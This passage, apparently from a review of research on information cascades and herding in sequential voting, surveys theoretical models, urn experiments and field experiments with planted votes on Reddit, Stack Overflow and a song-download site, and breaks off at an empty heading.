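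Their result shows only that voters needn't follow one another. The third committee member voted no because they expected the last two to vote their own impressions. If they had expected the last two to vote yes regardless, their own vote couldn't have changed the outcome, and even a slight wish to have voted for the right side would have led them to vote yes. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, showed that this pattern can sustain itself too. In their model, everyone would like the others to choose correctly, and everyone agrees on how sure one should be before approving. Ali and Kartik proved that even a public-spirited voter has no reason to vote against the trend to stop a herd from forming if everyone else votes for whatever looks best on the evidence so far. The same committee could therefore vote independently or form a cascade, depending on what its members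 expect of one another.

People may also want to be on the winning side. *Bandwagons and Momentum in Sequential Voting* (Callander, 2007) models voters who are influenced by both this wish and their beliefs about which candidate is better. In the model, a bandwagon is certain to start eventually, though it may take more than the one or two favourable votes that set off an ordinary cascade. Callander found that voting in turn is better than voting simultaneously in lopsided elections, because of the bandwagons, and worse in close ones.

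*Sequential Voting with Externalities*, by Alon, Babaioff and colleagues, is motivated by likes on social networks, where friends can see who voted for what. There is no correct answer in its model, and voters' personal tastes are split evenly between options A and B. Each voter wants their favourite to win but would also rather not have voted against the eventual winner. Voting stops when one option leads by M votes. Suppose M is 100 and B leads by 99. A voter who prefers A could reduce the lead to 98, but even if everyone afterwards voted purely by taste, A would win only 1% of the time. Unless they care enormously about A, they vote for B. Voters at a lead of 98 can foresee this, so the same reasoning applies to them and to voters at each smaller lead, down to a small lead whose size depends on how much people value their favourite and how much they value siding with the winner. That size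 is the same whether M is 100 or a million.

### A vote that never closes

Voting on a comment has no closing date and produces no winner, which undermines Dekel and Piccione's argument more than the others. Voters in their model can ignore early votes because they consider only the case in which their own vote is decisive. On a forum, each vote moves the score by one, and later votes can reverse that change. There may be cut-offs, such as the score below which a Slashdot reader chose to hide comments, but readers choose different ones, so there is no single result for a vote to decide.

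Ali and Kartik's model allows for a voter who fits this setting better, one who wants good options to get as many votes as possible and bad ones as few as possible, whether or not the winner changes. Suppose such a voter dislikes a comment that two people have upvoted, both on their own impressions, and that impressions are right 70% of the time. The comment is still 70% likely to be good, so an upvote will probably bring its score closer to what it deserves, even if every later voter ignores the score. Such voters therefore can't all keep voting their own impressions, as Dekel and Piccione's committee could, because each would have a reason to start following the lead.

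So two people who both want an accurate score can behave in opposite ways. Someone who wants good comments to have high scores has reason to follow the earlier votes, while someone who wants the score to combine as many separate opinions as possible, as jimrandomh recommended, has reason to ignore them. A site's instructions could plausibly influence which of these people do. Ali and Kartik's paper doesn't show how the first group would behave in every case, since little is known about what other stable patterns exist once voters care about margins.

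Alon and colleagues' result also applies reasonably well where likes appear under people's names. It requires a winner, but the lead that starts the herd is the same however far off the end of the vote is, so a vote that practically never ends should behave in much the same way. On a site with anonymous votes, people would presumably be much less afraid of having backed the loser.

### How sure a single reader can be

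The third condition is that votes are coarse and private signals are weak, so other readers can't see one dissenter's evidence. One objection is that some readers know a great deal. A chemist who spots a fatal error in a chemistry comment won't be swayed by forty upvotes.

Smith and Sørensen (2000), whose result Bikhchandani and colleagues set out, showed that an endless line of voters is certain to settle on the right verdict if and only if their private signals are unbounded. Signals are unbounded if, for any level of certainty short of 100%, there is some chance that a voter's private impression will make them surer than that, in either direction. They are bounded if there is a limit to how sure a private impression can make anyone.

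Two examples from the survey show the difference. Let each reader's impression be a number s between 0 and 1, where higher is more favourable, and suppose good and bad comments are equally common.

In the unbounded example, the probability density of s is 2s for a good comment and 2 − 2s for a bad one. A reader with impression s should therefore think the comment is good with probability s, so one reader in a hundred is more than 99% sure that it is good, and one in a hundred is more than 99% sure that it is bad. Suppose the votes so far put the odds that a bad comment is good at 99:1. About one reader in fifty will be confident enough to vote against it. Everyone can tell that this reader must have had very strong evidence, so that single vote moves the odds from 99:1 in favour to about 2:1 against.

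In the bounded example the densities are ½ + s and 3/2 − s. A reader's own impression can make them at most 75% sure, which is odds of 3:1. If the first readers all vote up, the odds that the comment is good rise to 1.67:1, then 2.14:1, then 2.46:1, approaching 3:1 without reaching it. A sufficiently unimpressed reader could still vote down at any point, so this isn't strictly a cascade, but such readers become rare so quickly that the run may never end. About 15% of bad comments would receive upvotes from every reader, and the crowd would settle on the right verdict only 75% of the time. Smith and Sørensen call this a limit cascade, and in practice it is no better than an ordinary one.

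The theorem is of limited use to a designer. No amount of data can show whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or never occurs, and even when learning is certain, it can be extremely slow. If a comment gets only thirty votes, an expert who would have cast the three-thousandth has no effect on its rating. A designer needs to know how often readers with near-conclusive evidence appear among the people who actually vote.

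Later voters also have to notice the dissent. In the unbounded example, they know that the dissenter voted against a 99:1 consensus. On a site that shows only the net score, they would see the score drop from 40 to 39, and most would arrive too late to see the change. In the basic model this isn't a problem, because the net score contains everything a voter needs.

In theory, a very small addition to the vote can restore learning. *Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018) keeps the public record of votes and the weak private signals, but lets each person privately ask the previous one a single yes-or-no question. During a run of approvals, people use the question to pass along whether several readers in a row have privately liked the item. Such streaks are rarer for bad items, so if none has occurred after a long time, somebody eventually has enough evidence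 to break the run. The scheme needs carefully designed questions, honest answers, and people willing to relay messages that don't help them, so it is more useful for showing how little extra information is needed than as a guide to running a forum.

### Finer rating scales

Giving people more options is a more familiar way to let them show doubt. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a scale with evenly spaced points from 0 to 1, where a bad item is worth 0 and a good one 1. People choose the point closest to their estimate of the chance that the item is good, and follow their own impression if two points are equally close. The table gives the results for people who are right 70% of the time. The lead is the size of the difference between the numbers of favourable and unfavourable impressions, and the error is the root-mean-square distance between the final rating and the truth.

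| Points on the scale | Lead at which copying starts | Error of the final rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | None needed | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.18 |

Adding a midpoint to a two-point scale makes the ratings less informative. The first person is 70% sure at most, and 0.7 is closer to the midpoint than to 1, so they choose the midpoint whatever they think. The next person learns nothing from this and does the same, as does everyone after them. Five points work much better, because someone who is 70% sure can choose 0.75. Nobody then copies the others until one side leads by four, and the crowd ends up at the wrong end of the scale only about 3% of the time.

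Even a fine scale fails when people's impressions are very weak. If people are right 51% of the time and rate on a 49-point scale, the points are about 0.021 apart, so 0.51 is nearest to the midpoint. The first person's rating then reveals nothing, just as on a three-point scale. The number of points a scale needs therefore depends on how much a typical reader knows.

These figures assume that people rate an item by their best estimate after seeing the earlier ratings. If they instead rate how much they personally enjoyed it, they need not copy earlier ratings. Coarse scales also do less harm when voters want to inform one another, because voters can agree to use the few options to pass on their own evidence. LessWrong's strong and weak votes are a small step in this direction.

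### Voting without reading

Voters need time to read before they can form an impression, which the analysis so far has left out. When a score is displayed, they can skip the reading and rely on the score.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show how damaging this can be when people want only to choose correctly. If forming an impression takes any effort, and the first person thinks it worth the effort, the second person won't form their own. The first choice is already as reliable as the second person's impression would be, so reading the item could at most leave them undecided. The second person therefore copies the first, and so does everyone after them. If each reader's own impression would be right 70% of the time, the crowd is also right 70% of the time. It would be right 84% of the time if reading took no effort and undecided readers followed their own impressions. Neither expert readers nor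 a finer scale removes the problem. In several models in the survey, learning eventually stops unless some people can always gather information with almost no effort.

Forum readers usually have another reason to read a comment, since they want to know what it says. By the time they vote, they have already made the effort to read it, and someone who hasn't read a comment has little reason to vote on it. The result applies better to people who must submit a rating whether or not they are interested, such as paid raters who can see earlier scores and whose pay doesn't depend on how carefully they rate. On forums, the score is more likely to affect which items people read. One participant in the 2009 discussion sorted posts from highest score to lowest and read until time or interest ran out.

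The table applies the three conditions to different ways of collecting opinions.

| Setting | Are earlier choices visible? | Does the voter gain by being right? | Can one vote show strong evidence? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two restaurants | Yes | Yes, a better meal | No | A cascade |
| Anonymous up-or-down votes with a displayed score | Yes, if voters look | No | No | A cascade if voters back the likelier verdict; none if they report their own impressions |
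| Voting towards a target score | Yes | No | Only through the score at which it was cast | No ordinary cascade, but the result depends on the order of votes |
| Likes under the voter's own name | Yes | No, but they may gain by siding with the majority | No | Herding after a small lead, even with no right answer |
| Five-point ratings with earlier ratings displayed | Yes | No | Partly | Copying starts later than with two options, if people rate by best estimate |
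| Bets on a moderator's decision with earlier bets displayed | Yes | Yes, money | Yes, through the stake | Bettors use earlier bets, but large stakes can reveal dissent |
| Committee members voting in turn | Yes | Yes, a better decision for all | No | Independent voting or a cascade, depending on what members expect of one another |
| Up-or-down votes with the score hidden | No | No | No | Independent votes |

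## Laboratory tests of whether people copy as the model says

On a website, a vote from someone who copied earlier voters looks the same as a vote from someone who independently agreed with them. Experimenters can tell the two apart in a laboratory because they give each person a private signal and observe whether the person acts on it.

### The urn experiment

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) introduced the standard test. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in the first urn are one colour, and two thirds of those in the second are the other colour. Six people each draw a ball from the chosen urn, look at it privately and put it back. They then take turns to guess publicly which urn was picked, and earn money if they are right. Each person's ball is their private signal, and it points to the correct urn two thirds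 of the time. The set-up matches the cascade model almost exactly, with guesses in place of votes.

Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the model predicted them. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, later tallied the results again, counting a run as started once one urn led by two guesses. In 64% of the 45 rounds, a run started and lasted to the sixth person. In another 27%, a run started but somebody broke it. People whose own ball contradicted a run went against it more than a quarter of the time, though the model predicts that this never happens. Nearly 5% of those whose ball agreed with the run also went against it.

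Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades: Replication and an Extension to Majority Rule and Conformity Rewarding Institutions*, repeated the experiment with groups of ten. By Goeree and colleagues' count, 62% of the 89 rounds ended in an unbroken run, whereas the model predicts that practically all of them would.

Because of these dissenters, each further guess in a run adds a little information, whereas in the model it adds none. If people go against a run 25% of the time when their ball contradicts it and 5% of the time when it doesn't, each further guess in the run raises the odds that the run is correct by about 8%. About nine such guesses provide as much evidence as one independent draw. A single dissent reduces the odds by more than a third.

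### Telling a cascade from agreement

When someone draws a ball that matches the run of earlier choices and then follows the run, their choice doesn't show whether they would have ignored a ball that didn't match. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, designed an experiment to find out. Each person's private signal is a number between −10 and 10, and people choose A if they think everyone's numbers add up to more than zero and B if they think the total is less. Before seeing their own number, they look at the earlier choices and name a cutoff, which commits them to A if their number is above it and B if it is below.

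A cutoff of 0 means the earlier choices had no influence. A cutoff of −10 means the person will choose A whatever their number is, which is a cascade. A person with a cutoff of −6 will probably join a run of A's, but a number below −6 would still change their mind.

If the first person uses a cutoff of 0 and chooses A, their number is 5 on average, so the second person should choose A unless their own number is below −5. If the second person also chooses A, the second person's number averages 2.5, and the third person's cutoff should be −7.5. If the third also chooses A, the fourth's cutoff should be −8.75. As long as everyone keeps choosing A, the cutoffs approach −10 without reaching it, so perfectly rational people in this experiment would often act alike but would never be in a strict cascade. Çelen and Kariv interpreted their subjects' cutoffs with a model that allows for errors in earlier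 decisions. Anyone who suspects such errors has good reason to set a cutoff closer to zero.

### Runs that break and correct themselves

Six or ten people are too few to show whether a run lasts. Goeree and colleagues used sequences of 20 and 40 people and paid them a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The balls pointed to the correct urn either five ninths or six ninths of the time.

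Only 25 of the 322 sequences contained a run that lasted to the end. With 40 people and the weaker signal, a typical sequence had seven or eight runs, which lasted an average of two guesses beyond the pair that started them. The stronger signal produced about four runs per sequence, with an average length of about eight guesses.

The breaks were informative, because 84% of the people who broke a run had drawn a ball that contradicted it. After a break, the same run usually started again. But a wrong run that broke gave way to a correct one more than 21% of the time, while a correct run that broke gave way to a wrong one less than 6% of the time. Runs late in a sequence were therefore more likely to be correct than early ones.

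Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when they expect to lose little by them. People whose own ball contradicts a run expect to lose less by going against it, so they do it more often, and their dissent is evidence of which ball they drew. If everyone understands this, the group is certain to learn the truth eventually.

### How much weight people give their own evidence

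People also trust their own signals more than they should. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this kind. Someone trying to be right should abandon their own signal as soon as it is more likely wrong than right. The average person did so only when the odds against it were worse than 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most people did not do it. Weizsäcker calculated that they earned 53% of what they could have in these situations, barely more than by guessing at random.

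Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, that he had estimated the signals' reliability from the data, although the experimenters had set and announced the true figures. The estimates could make people look less rational than they were. But Goeree and colleagues used the true figures and also found that subjects overweighted their own signals, behaving as though they had drawn their own ball about two and a half times.

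The 2-to-1 threshold also helps explain when runs last. Suppose the first two people guess according to their own balls and agree, but the third person's ball contradicts them. The table shows how likely that ball is to be wrong, alongside what happened in the 20-person sequences. The last row comes from a single extra session.

| Chance that a ball points to the correct urn | Odds that the third person's ball is wrong | Sequences with an unbroken run | Chance that two matching guesses are both wrong |
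|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 1.25 to 1 | 5 of 116 | 39% |
| 6/9 | 2 to 1 | 12 of 90 | 20% |
| 3/4 | 3 to 1 | 28 of 30 | 10% |

The third person should copy in all three cases according to the cascade model, but only in the last according to Weizsäcker's threshold. People in these experiments copied most consistently in that last case, where nearly every run lasted and copying was least likely to mislead them.

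Overweighting their own impressions makes people wrong more often individually but improves the tally. If readers are right 60% of the time and abandon their own impression only when the odds against it exceed 2 to 1, they will ignore a lead of two votes and start copying at a lead of three. A reader whose impression goes against a lead of two is right only 40% of the time by sticking with it, and would be right 60% of the time by copying. But the crowd settles on the correct verdict 77% of the time, compared with 63% in the basic model and 85% for a secret ballot of 25 people. Hal Finney thought voters should deliberately favor their own impressions, as these readers do by mistake.

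### Counting one opinion many times

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied an error with the opposite effect, called naive inference. It is the extreme case of underestimating how much others copy, since a naive person assumes that everyone before them acted only on a private signal.

Suppose ten people in a row have upvoted a comment, and each would be right 70% of the time on their own. A naive reader treats the votes as ten independent opinions and puts the odds that the comment is good at about 4,800 to 1. In the basic cascade model, the correct odds are only about 3 to 1, so a public note saying the comment is bad can lead a reader who knows those odds and disliked the comment to vote against it, even if such notes are right only 60% of the time. For a naive reader who disliked the comment to do the same, the note would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time.

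Naive inference does even more damage when people can express how confident they are. Suppose each reader announces exactly how strong they think the evidence is, measured in net likes, and everyone sees all the earlier announcements. A naive reader adds these together and adds their own impression to the total. In the table, the first two readers like the comment and everyone after them dislikes it.

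| Reader | Own impression | Correct total | Naive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Like | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Like | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | Dislike | +1 | +2 |
| 4 | Dislike | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | Dislike | −1 | +8 |
| 10 | Dislike | −6 | +256 |

The third reader's total includes the first reader's opinion twice, once from each earlier announcement, and the tenth reader's includes it 256 times. Eight of the ten dislike the comment, yet the tenth is as sure that it is good as would be justified if 256 readers had all liked it. A finer rating scale, which helps rational voters, can therefore make things worse for naive ones.

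The same person can overweight their own impression and also make the naive inference that each upvote is a separate opinion. Someone who counts their own impression two and a half times will resist a lead of two votes, but forty upvotes will easily outweigh that impression. Overweighting probably matters most early in a sequence, and naive inference later, when the score is large.

### Whether people notice copying

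*Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, by Richardson, Davis and Keil, reviews several urn studies that are relevant to naive inference. In one, by Xie and Hayes, people saw a group of informants all name the same colour. They trusted the group just as much when its members had heard one another's answers as when each had answered privately. When asked to compare the two procedures, about a quarter of people had no preference, and the rest split roughly evenly over which was more informative. In an earlier study by Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, people became more sceptical if one of three informants disagreed, or if all three had based their answers on the same ball.

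Richardson and colleagues doubt that this shows people generally overlook copying. In everyday life people often stick to their own judgement more than they should, so people have little reason to expect an informant to disregard their own ball after hearing one or two guesses. The urn experiments support this, since most people whose ball contradicted a short run of guesses trusted the ball when signals were weak.

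In three experiments, Richardson and colleagues gave people a social reason to suspect copying. Participants read about a team of five choosing between a blue and a yellow model aeroplane, and predicted what the members would say. Four members privately preferred blue, but the one who preferred yellow spoke first. When this person had no name or description, 46 of 120 participants expected at least one teammate to switch to yellow, compared with 88 of 118 when the story called him very popular. In both versions, about three quarters thought all the teammates would still privately believe blue was better. Participants mostly favoured blue themselves, whatever they expected the team to say.

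In the second experiment, participants saw only the public votes, which were all for yellow, and rated their own view on a 20-point scale from blue to yellow. The average rating was 3.7 points to the yellow side of the midpoint when the first speaker was unnamed and 2.4 points when he was popular. Participants therefore discounted the votes somewhat when the first speaker was popular, even without knowing what the team privately believed, but they still followed the majority. In the third experiment, the lone dissenter spoke last, and about nine in ten participants expected the team to choose blue even when he was popular.

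People can evidently recognise that public agreement may be insincere when there is an obvious motive for it. With an anonymous score, there is no popular first speaker to make readers suspicious, so they may be more inclined to trust it. However, the experiments measured only what people expect of others, and someone who recognises that a teammate's vote is insincere might still copy it on their own turn.

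### When the group votes

In most of the urn experiments, people are paid for their own guesses. Hung and Plott also tried paying them according to whether the majority was right. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran cite the result in *The dark side of the vote* (2019) as evidence that groups can make better decisions when people vote in turn than when they choose in turn for themselves. When Hung and Plott instead rewarded people for conforming, they saw substantial cascades.

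Morton and colleagues' own experiment replaced the urns with quiz questions, so that people could be wrong for the same reasons. Danish students voted in groups of five on 30 questions with two possible answers each. Everyone in a group earned 10 kroner if the majority was right, regardless of their own vote. Students gave a first answer, some groups then saw how earlier participants had split on the same question, and all students could then change their answers.

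The questions were easy, hard or misleading, depending on how well people did when they answered alone. At most 40% of people got a misleading question right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Questions | Individuals, no information | Groups, no information | Individuals shown earlier votes | Groups shown earlier votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (15) | 76% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Hard (7) | 50% | 53% | 45% | 41% |
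| Misleading (8) | 36% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| All 30 | 59% | 63% | 60% | 60% |

Seeing the earlier votes helped groups on easy questions and hurt them badly on misleading ones. The difference on hard questions could be due to chance. Seeing the votes did not improve the groups' results over the whole quiz, though that depends on how many misleading questions the experimenters included.

The figures that students saw came from 45 or 50 people who had voted without seeing others' votes, so they accurately reported the crowd's independent opinion, and the mistakes were not caused by unlucky early votes. If the answer key stands in for the overseer, the misleading questions are cases of standing disagreement between the crowd and the overseer. Showing people the votes widened that disagreement by winning over voters who had been right, and the share of correct individual votes fell from 36% to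 20%. A model built to predict the overseer's judgement from the votes would have lost nearly half of the correct dissenting votes it needed to learn from.

A designer could probably have achieved the gain on easy questions without showing anyone the votes. The groups of five improved because they drew on the opinions of dozens of other people, and adding up those people's votes would have identified the popular answer.

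Other groups learned what percentage of earlier participants had been right, but not which answer they had chosen. Anyone told that most people got a question wrong should switch to the answer they find less convincing. If everyone did this on a question that 36% of people get right, groups of five would be correct about 75% of the time. The actual groups were correct on 29% of the misleading questions, almost exactly as often as groups that were told nothing. Overconfidence may partly explain this. The 25 students who answered alone in a separate session guessed on average that they had got 67% of the questions right, but they had got 60% right. Only one student thought they had been wrong more often than right.

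The votes that participants saw came from other groups, so the experiment doesn't test Dekel and Piccione's argument that voters can ignore earlier votes in their own election. It is closer to the situation of a reader who sees a comment that already has a large score, except that the reader earns nothing for being right.

### Which predictions hold

The experiments support the model's claims that early choices influence later ones and that groups can agree on the wrong answer. In two of Goeree and colleagues' sequences, everyone guessed wrong. The model's prediction that runs never end fails when private signals are weak, and its assumption that people weigh evidence by Bayes' rule fails generally.

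People also start some cascades that the theory rules out. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck had people decide whether to invest in a setting equivalent to a site that shows only likes. Cascades of rejection started, even though they shouldn't be possible in that setting. One reader after another could therefore pass over a post with few likes, even though none of them can see any votes against it.

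The longest of these sequences had only 40 people. In Goeree and colleagues' model, the longer a run lasts, the less likely it is to break, and naive inference would have the same effect. A wrong verdict supported by thousands of votes may therefore be much harder to overturn than one in the laboratory. Testing that requires experiments on live websites.

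## How visible scores change votes on real sites

Records of past votes on a website can't show how far voters copied one another. If products with high early ratings also get high later ones, later customers may have followed earlier ones, or the products may just be good. Lederrey and West (2018) pointed out in *When Sheep Shop* that such records don't show how customers would have rated the same product if its first ratings had been different. To find out, researchers have to change the score visitors see, change where the item appears, or let separate crowds vote on it.

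### Why votes on one item agree

Voters may agree because an item really is good or bad. They may also be in an information cascade, following earlier votes because those outweigh their own impression. Or they may be conforming, which means going along with the majority for reasons unrelated to who is right, such as wanting to fit in or back a winner. In *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information* (2025), people chose opinions about inkblots and later received messages meant to change their choices. An inkblot has no right answer, so there is little to learn from the messages, and anyone who switches in such an experiment is probably conforming. There is also some evidence of conformity in elections. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites evidence that French voters were more likely to back the expected winner when exit polls were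 available before they voted, and that Brazilians who could see official tallies in 2018 moved towards the front-runner.

Other causes affect which votes are cast without changing anyone's opinion. Position bias is the extra votes an item receives because it appears where more people see it. Selection means the people who vote differ from those who don't. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025) starts from the observation that active users often dominate these discussions while most people stay silent. Coordinated manipulation means a group votes together to push an item up or down, for example to sell a product.

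The table shows what each cause would predict if it acted alone.

| Cause | If the site hides the score but keeps the order | If the site moves the item down the page | If two similar crowds vote separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | Voters still agree | Voters still agree | Both crowds reach the same verdict |
| Information cascade | Votes become as mixed as people's own impressions | No change while the score stays visible | The crowds may reach opposite verdicts |
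| Conformity | Votes become as mixed as people's own impressions | No change while the score stays visible | The crowds may reach opposite verdicts |
| Position bias | No change | Fewer votes, with the same share of upvotes | Totals differ if the item starts in different places or early votes move it |
| Selection of who votes | No change, unless the score was attracting particular people | Changes if different people read that far down | Same verdict if the same kinds of people vote |
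| Coordinated manipulation | The planted votes remain, but nobody else follows them | The planted votes remain, because the group knows where to look | The crowd that the group ignores votes normally |

None of these tests distinguishes a cascade from conformity. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see how easily outside evidence overturns a long run of votes.

### One false vote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports the best-known test, an experiment on 101,281 comments at an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone as a control group. The site did not sort comments by popularity, so a false vote changed a comment's score but not its position, and position bias could not explain the results.

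A false upvote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to upvote it. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 66 would after a false upvote. Later readers did not correct the error by downvoting, and the comments' final ratings averaged 25% higher than the control group's. The comments were also 30% more likely to end with a very high rating, according to MIT News.

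False downvotes had a different effect. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, a review of research in this area, explains that they attracted extra downvotes but even more extra upvotes. The comments' final scores were slightly higher than the control group's, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

The basic cascade model treats upvotes and downvotes symmetrically, so a false downvote should do as much harm as a false upvote does good. The effects would be less symmetrical on a site where readers expect most comments to be good, but a false downvote should still matter. In Johnicholas's example of a forum where 60% of posts are good, the crowd ends up approving 67% of posts. If every post began with a false vote that readers took to be genuine, the crowd would approve all posts if that vote was an upvote and 48% if it was a downvote. The model therefore predicts that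 false downvotes would lower approval by 19 percentage points even on this forum, whereas readers in the experiment made up the whole loss.

Voting towards a target score doesn't explain the pattern either. Someone who thinks a comment deserves a score of zero would upvote it at −1, which fits how voters corrected false downvotes. But the same person would downvote it at +1, and false upvotes attracted no additional downvotes.

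### Why the downvotes did not last

Muchnik and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changed opinions, higher turnout and a general habit of upvoting on the site. To see how these could combine, suppose a comment would normally get 100 votes, 80% of them upvotes. A false vote in either direction makes people notice the comment, which raises turnout by 12%, and shifts the share of upvotes by three percentage points in its own direction. These figures exclude the false vote itself.

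| | Upvotes | Downvotes | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false vote | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| False upvote | 93 | 19 | +74 |
| False downvote | 86 | 26 | +60 |

The false votes change opinions by the same amount in each direction, but false upvotes change the final scores more than false downvotes do. Higher turnout on a site where people mostly upvote raises every score, which adds to the effect of a false upvote and cancels that of a false downvote. The sociologist Duncan Watts similarly told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to explain if the site had a general positive bias. Aral emphasised psychology more, suggesting that people are more sceptical of others' negative votes and more inclined to correct them.

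The researchers observed the same users many times, so they could partly separate changed opinions from changes in who voted. Taylor writes in a summary on his website, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that they found little evidence that false votes attracted different types of voter. But within groups of similar users, the false votes changed the proportion of upvotes. At least some people therefore voted differently because of the score, which is social influence bias in the strict sense.

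That doesn't explain why they changed their minds. They may have taken the upvote as evidence that the comment was good, or they may have liked agreeing with someone. The effect depended on whether people were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies, which fits both explanations, since people may trust their friends' judgement and also want to please them. The researchers detected herding on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, fun or general news. A cascade should be most likely where readers are least sure of their own opinions, and it isn't obvious why they would be less sure about politics than about economics.

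### When the score also decides the position

*Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, inferred that the bias would be worse on forums that sort comments by score, as LessWrong did. On such a site, a false vote changes both the score shown beside an item and how many readers see the item.

Reddit ranked the posts in each of its communities, called subreddits, by the logarithm of their net score minus a penalty for age, according to *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015). Raising a post's score from 1 to 2 therefore helped it as much as raising it from 100 to 200, so early votes affected its position far more than later ones.

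In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) repeated the false-vote experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and, after a random delay of up to an hour, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A separate program did the same with comments. The researchers looked up the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

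| | Number in the experiment | Average effect of a false upvote | Average effect of a false downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 93,019 | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Comments | 96,486 | No significant gain | −37.4% |

Few posts on Reddit attract much attention, and more than half of those in the experiment ended with a score of 2 or less. The false upvote had its largest effect at high scores. It made a post 7.9% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000.

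Glenski and Weninger are confident that the gain for posts came largely from visibility. An upvote moved the post up the page, more people saw it, and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. They suspect that visibility also explains the heavy loss for comments. Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments by default, so a single downvote could hide a new comment in a long discussion. They couldn't check this because they didn't record each comment's position.

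The two experiments may disagree about downvotes because the sites displayed comments differently. Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. The unnamed site didn't sort comments by score, so a downvoted comment kept its place and other readers upvoted it. On Reddit, it may have dropped out of view before anyone could. If so, the LessWrong post's prediction was right about downvotes. It was wrong about upvotes, which had a smaller average effect on Reddit than on the unnamed site, although the two sites differed in many other ways.

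A more recent experiment found the same mixture of effects on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where votes also affect ranking. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave upvotes to randomly chosen new questions in 2022 and compared 22,856 questions four weeks later. Questions with a false upvote had about 12 more views than the control group's average of 75. Their chance of receiving a new answer was 65%, compared with 56% for the control group, and their scores were about 0.2 points higher than the control group's average, which was close to zero. A second false upvote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. About a third of the sampled questions dropped out, often because someone had deleted them, and the control group lost more than the others, so these figures are approximate.

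Approval may also carry over to a person's later posts. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), accounts labelled as human or as bots gave Reddit users awards for various stated reasons. Recipients' posts over the next 12 hours attracted more votes than the control group's only when the account was labelled as human and gave a moral reason. The difference was barely significant and appeared in only one of several conditions, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

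### The same songs in separate worlds

Experiments with false votes measure what a small push does to an average item, but not how much an item's success depends on luck. Measuring that requires several crowds to vote on the same items without seeing one another's votes. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) used a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's download counts started from zero.

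A song's share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts served as the measure of its quality, because these visitors chose independently. It shows how much this audience liked the song, rather than what an expert thought of the music.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among the independent visitors. Success also became less predictable. A song's share of downloads differed more between two of the worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so sampling error can't explain the differences. Better songs did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other result was possible. Songs of medium quality varied most in rank, while the best varied most in share of downloads.

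The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, so a song's count could not affect its position. The counts alone increased both inequality and unpredictability. In the second version, visitors who saw the counts also saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, and both effects became stronger. This suggests that position bias adds to the effect of a visible count, although sorting the list also made the counts easier to notice.

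In a later analysis of the same data, which Stoddard describes, Krumme and colleagues found that the counts influenced which songs people listened to but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Salganik and colleagues themselves called the collective behaviour similar but not identical to information cascades.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), 12,207 people used a version of the site that at one point reversed the songs' popularity, so the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity gradually became real, but the market as a whole did not stay reversed. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reproduced the main finding, that separate groups develop different favourites, using AI-generated pictures of imaginary hybrid animals. The result is therefore not limited to music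 or to teenagers in the early 2000s.

Links that are posted to Reddit more than once provide a rougher version of this test. *The anatomy of Reddit* (2018) reports Gilbert's finding that users overlooked 52% of the site's most popular links the first time they were submitted. A later submission may have a different title or appear at a busier hour, but the quality of half of these links is unlikely to have changed between submissions.

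Reposting also makes an unlucky start matter less, because a video that many people like gets more chances. Stoddard studied 61,110 YouTube videos that people posted to Reddit's main video community in 2012. Videos with more than a million YouTube views were submitted 3.6 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for all videos. Of the videos with more than a million views that eventually did well on Reddit, only 59% did so on the first attempt.

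### How much position matters

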